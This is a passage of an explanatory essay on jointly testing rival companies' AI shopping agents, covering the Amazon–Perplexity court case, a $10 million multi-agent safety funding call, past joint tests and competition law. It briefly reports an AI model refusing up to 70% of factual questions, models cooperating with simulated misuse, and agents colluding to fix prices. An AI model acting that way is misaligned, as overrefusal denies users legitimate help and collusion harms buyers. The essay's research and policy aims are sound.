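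The ruling depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking.

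Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the limits of the decision. A company might still be liable if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. Amazon can still sue for breach of contract. The ruling also isn't a final judgment on the case, because the appeal concerned a temporary order.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. A joint test could have checked that claim by giving the assistant a few hundred shopping lists and comparing its choices with the best available. The result would have helped either Amazon or Perplexity, but neither company could have known in advance which one it would help.

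Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The case is now back in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest reported step, an amended complaint that Amazon filed on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

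Losing the appeal hasn't forced Amazon to admit other companies' agents. A day before filing the new complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

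Amazon may have good security reasons for this, but it also competes with the companies it blocks. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a "Buy For Me" feature that makes purchases on other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also says it must filter out AI traffic before it charges its advertisers.

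A platform could use a safety test to exclude rivals whose agents would pass a fair one. An independent organisation should therefore run the test and publish the pass mark in advance.

### Protocols that rivals share

Rivals have found it easier to agree on how agents exchange messages than on which agents to admit. In June 2025, Google handed its Agent2Agent protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, with Amazon's cloud business among the founding supporters. Amazon can support the protocol and still keep other companies' agents out of its shop. In *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and how payments will work.

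A protocol could still make joint tests easier. An agent that uses Agent2Agent publishes an "agent card", a short file that describes its skills and gives a version number. The card could also name the agent's underlying model and include a signed test result, but the protocol requires neither. If it required both, a marketplace could check a new agent's results automatically, and testers would know when a new version had made those results out of date.

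Adding this sooner would be easier. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, protocols such as Agent2Agent tend to put usefulness before security and become hard to replace as more companies adopt them. The organisation therefore prefers to fund work that strengthens existing protocols.

### The $10 million call

That preference is part of a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, which five funders announced on 11 June 2026. They are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call has four priorities:

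- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can repeat one another's experiments.
- **The science of agent networks:** how the traits of individual agents lead to group behaviour, and how to detect dangerous abilities that only the group has.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and binding promises.
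- **Oversight and control:** ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to its source and stabilise a group that is out of control.

The funders treat testbeds as the first bottleneck because results in the other three areas are hard to compare without them. They want environments in which groups of leading models interact for long periods with realistic tools, memory and budgets. Schmidt Sciences also asks for ways to tell when a simulated result will hold in real use, which few experiments so far have tried to establish. One suggestion is to build simulations from records of real deployments. Another is to use small models trained to imitate large ones, which would make large populations practical to simulate if the imitations are accurate enough.

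The funders expect market forces to solve only some of the problems, but don't specify which. The ten-firm example suggests that companies will pay to fix failures that cost them money directly, such as a customer's agent that overspends, and will neglect tests that mostly benefit others. Price-fixing is a harder case because some of the companies that would have to pay for the tests profit from the harm.

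The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants in two sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, each lasting one or two years. The $10 million would pay for ten grants of $1 million or about 33 of $300,000, which could produce several good testbeds but not a permanent testing service. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce decisions in autumn but don't appear to have announced any awards by early December.

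A grant also can't force a company to enter its agent in a joint test. An academic team could buy access to several developers' models and build a realistic marketplace, but it would lack the scaffolds those companies use. Google DeepMind could help by entering Google's agents, which might make it harder for rivals to refuse.

### Precedents for joint testing

Two AI developers, a group of public institutes and a central bank have each organised a test that no participant could have run alone.

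| | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | AI safety institutes, 2025 | Bank of England, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Two rival developers | Public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission | About 50 financial firms |
| What they shared | Access to released models, and the results | Test tasks and methods | Each firm's planned reactions, with the Bank |
| Who paid | Each company ran its own tests | The public bodies | The Bank ran the exercise and the firms supplied staff |
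| What the test covered | Each model separately | Each agent separately | How the firms' reactions would combine |

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. In August, both published their findings, including some that were unfavorable to the other company. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models did.

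An exchange like this avoids much of the cost-sharing problem, because each company does part of the work and learns something about its own product. Both also face the same risk of embarrassment. But the method doesn't scale well, since ten developers would have to run 90 sets of tests for each to examine all the others. The two companies also didn't study how agents running on their models would treat each other when working for different principals.

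The companies' terms of service could also hinder joint testing. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken a ban on using Claude to build competing products, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. Other developers with similar bans would need to make the same exception before testing jointly with rivals.

The public institutes belong to an international network that governments set up to test advanced AI. The network's 2025 exercise was its third and the first to focus on agents. Singapore's institute led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led tests of hacking. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The participants mainly wanted to find out how to run such tests consistently, not to rank the models.

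A shared procedure could spare companies from taking a different test in every country, and public funding avoids the free-rider problem among companies. But although the institutes worked together, each agent did its tasks alone, so the institutes would need new tasks to study interactions. The institutes also used existing public tests, which are easy to share but may have been in the agents' training data.

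The Bank of England came closest to the question of what happens when different companies' agents meet. Its system-wide exploratory scenario began in 2023 and involved banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and others. The Bank described a sudden shock to financial markets after a rise in geopolitical tension, then ran two rounds:

1. Each firm told the Bank how it would react, for example by selling bonds or borrowing.
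2. The Bank worked out how those reactions would combine, described the resulting market to the firms and asked how they would respond to that.

The Bank's final report, in November 2024, showed that some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend in the crisis. Each plan could look sensible to the firm that made it, and nobody could have found the mismatch by examining one firm. Firms had less reason to hide their weaknesses because the exercise wasn't a pass-or-fail test of each one.

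The two rounds would be easy to adapt to a marketplace. A tester could announce that half the suppliers have closed, record how each company's agent responds, and then show every agent the new prices. This would be more reliable in one way, because a tester can observe what the agents do, while the financial firms could only report what they expected to do. Agents also respond within minutes, so a test could have hundreds of rounds.

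The Bank's position would be harder to copy because it already supervised many of the participants and worked with the regulators of others. No public body has a comparable relationship with the companies that deploy agents. The Bank also knew which firms mattered most in each market, while people testing agents have only rough estimates of who uses which model.

### What competition law lets rivals share

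The Bank's design also reduces a legal risk, because the firms gave their plans to the Bank and not to one another. A pricing agent's prompt may contain its owner's whole pricing strategy. If two competing sellers showed each other their prompts during a joint test, they could create evidence of an agreement, which prosecutors lack when agents only match public prices.

US law gives some protection to joint research, including testing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition before finding it illegal. Companies that notify the authorities of a project would also owe damages only for the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The protection doesn't cover exchanging information about prices, costs or customers that isn't needed for the research. The European Commission's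 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges of future prices as one of the most serious breaches of competition law.

Testers can mostly avoid these problems by using invented goods and costs. They can also give each company only its own detailed results, plus group averages. If the group has only two or three companies, though, each could infer a lot about the others from the averages, so testers might have to publish less.

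Acting on test results together is legally riskier than producing them together. If a test showed that price wars between agents were destabilising a market, sellers that agreed to train their agents to avoid price wars would be fixing prices, even if they only meant to stabilise the market. If ten developers agreed not to deal with any agent that failed a test, an excluded company could accuse them of a boycott. Each company should therefore decide separately how to respond to the results. A marketplace operator has more freedom to set its own conditions of entry, but a dominant one could still face a claim that it used them to shut out rivals.

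### One arrangement

Joint testing needs a method, funding, and someone with the authority to make companies take part. Of the three governance tiers, a marketplace with shared rules is the best place to combine these requirements.

The marketplace operator would require companies to take part in testing as a condition of entry. An independent tester would run a sandbox that copies the marketplace, and each company would connect its own agent to it. The tester would start with every pair of common agents, then try larger mixtures and shocks like the Bank of England's. The gaps in the coverage table, such as private channels between sellers on different developers' models, would be a sensible place to begin.

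Each company would get its own results, and the public would get failure rates for the marketplace as a whole. When a failure came from a combination of agents, the marketplace operator could change its rules, for example by adding a cooling-off period or closing a private channel, so no one would have to decide which developer should fix its model. Evidence of price-fixing would go directly to the competition authority, because the operator may profit from high prices.

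A small fee on each deal could pay for the tests. If the programme cost $2 million a year and agents made $1 billion in deals on the marketplace in that time, a 0.2% fee would cover it. A company with $50,000 in deals would pay $100, and one with $100 million would pay $200,000. Every company trading there would contribute, so none could get the tests for free. Public grants would pay for the open software and for tests of harm to people outside the marketplace.

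| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Cross-play experiments, contests with unseen scenarios and the Bank's two-round design | A test that combines them and uses companies' deployed agents |
| Sandbox | Research simulations | A permanent one that rival companies can enter |
| Identification | Message protocols and agent cards | Verified owners, model versions and test results |
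| Authority to exclude | Marketplaces' terms and technical blocks, with their legal force partly in dispute | A joint test as a condition of entry |
| Independent tester | Public institutes and non-profits that test AI | One with a mandate to test interactions between companies' agents |
| Money | Company research budgets and the $10 million call | Fees on deals and insurers' discounts |
| Action on price-fixing | Competition authorities | A routine way for testers to send them evidence |

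The most serious weakness is that companies can leave. If one marketplace charges for tests and looks for cartels while another does neither, sellers that profit from high prices have a reason to move. Buyers have a reason to stay, and large ones could agree to buy only on marketplaces that test, but competition law may restrict that agreement too. Sellers that expect to fail the test are the most likely to leave, since the fee is probably too small to drive many honest sellers away.

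The other gap is that developers may update a model without telling the deployer. Large deployers could insist on advance notice in their contracts, but small ones would need the operator to negotiate it for them, or a law that gives everyone the same notice.
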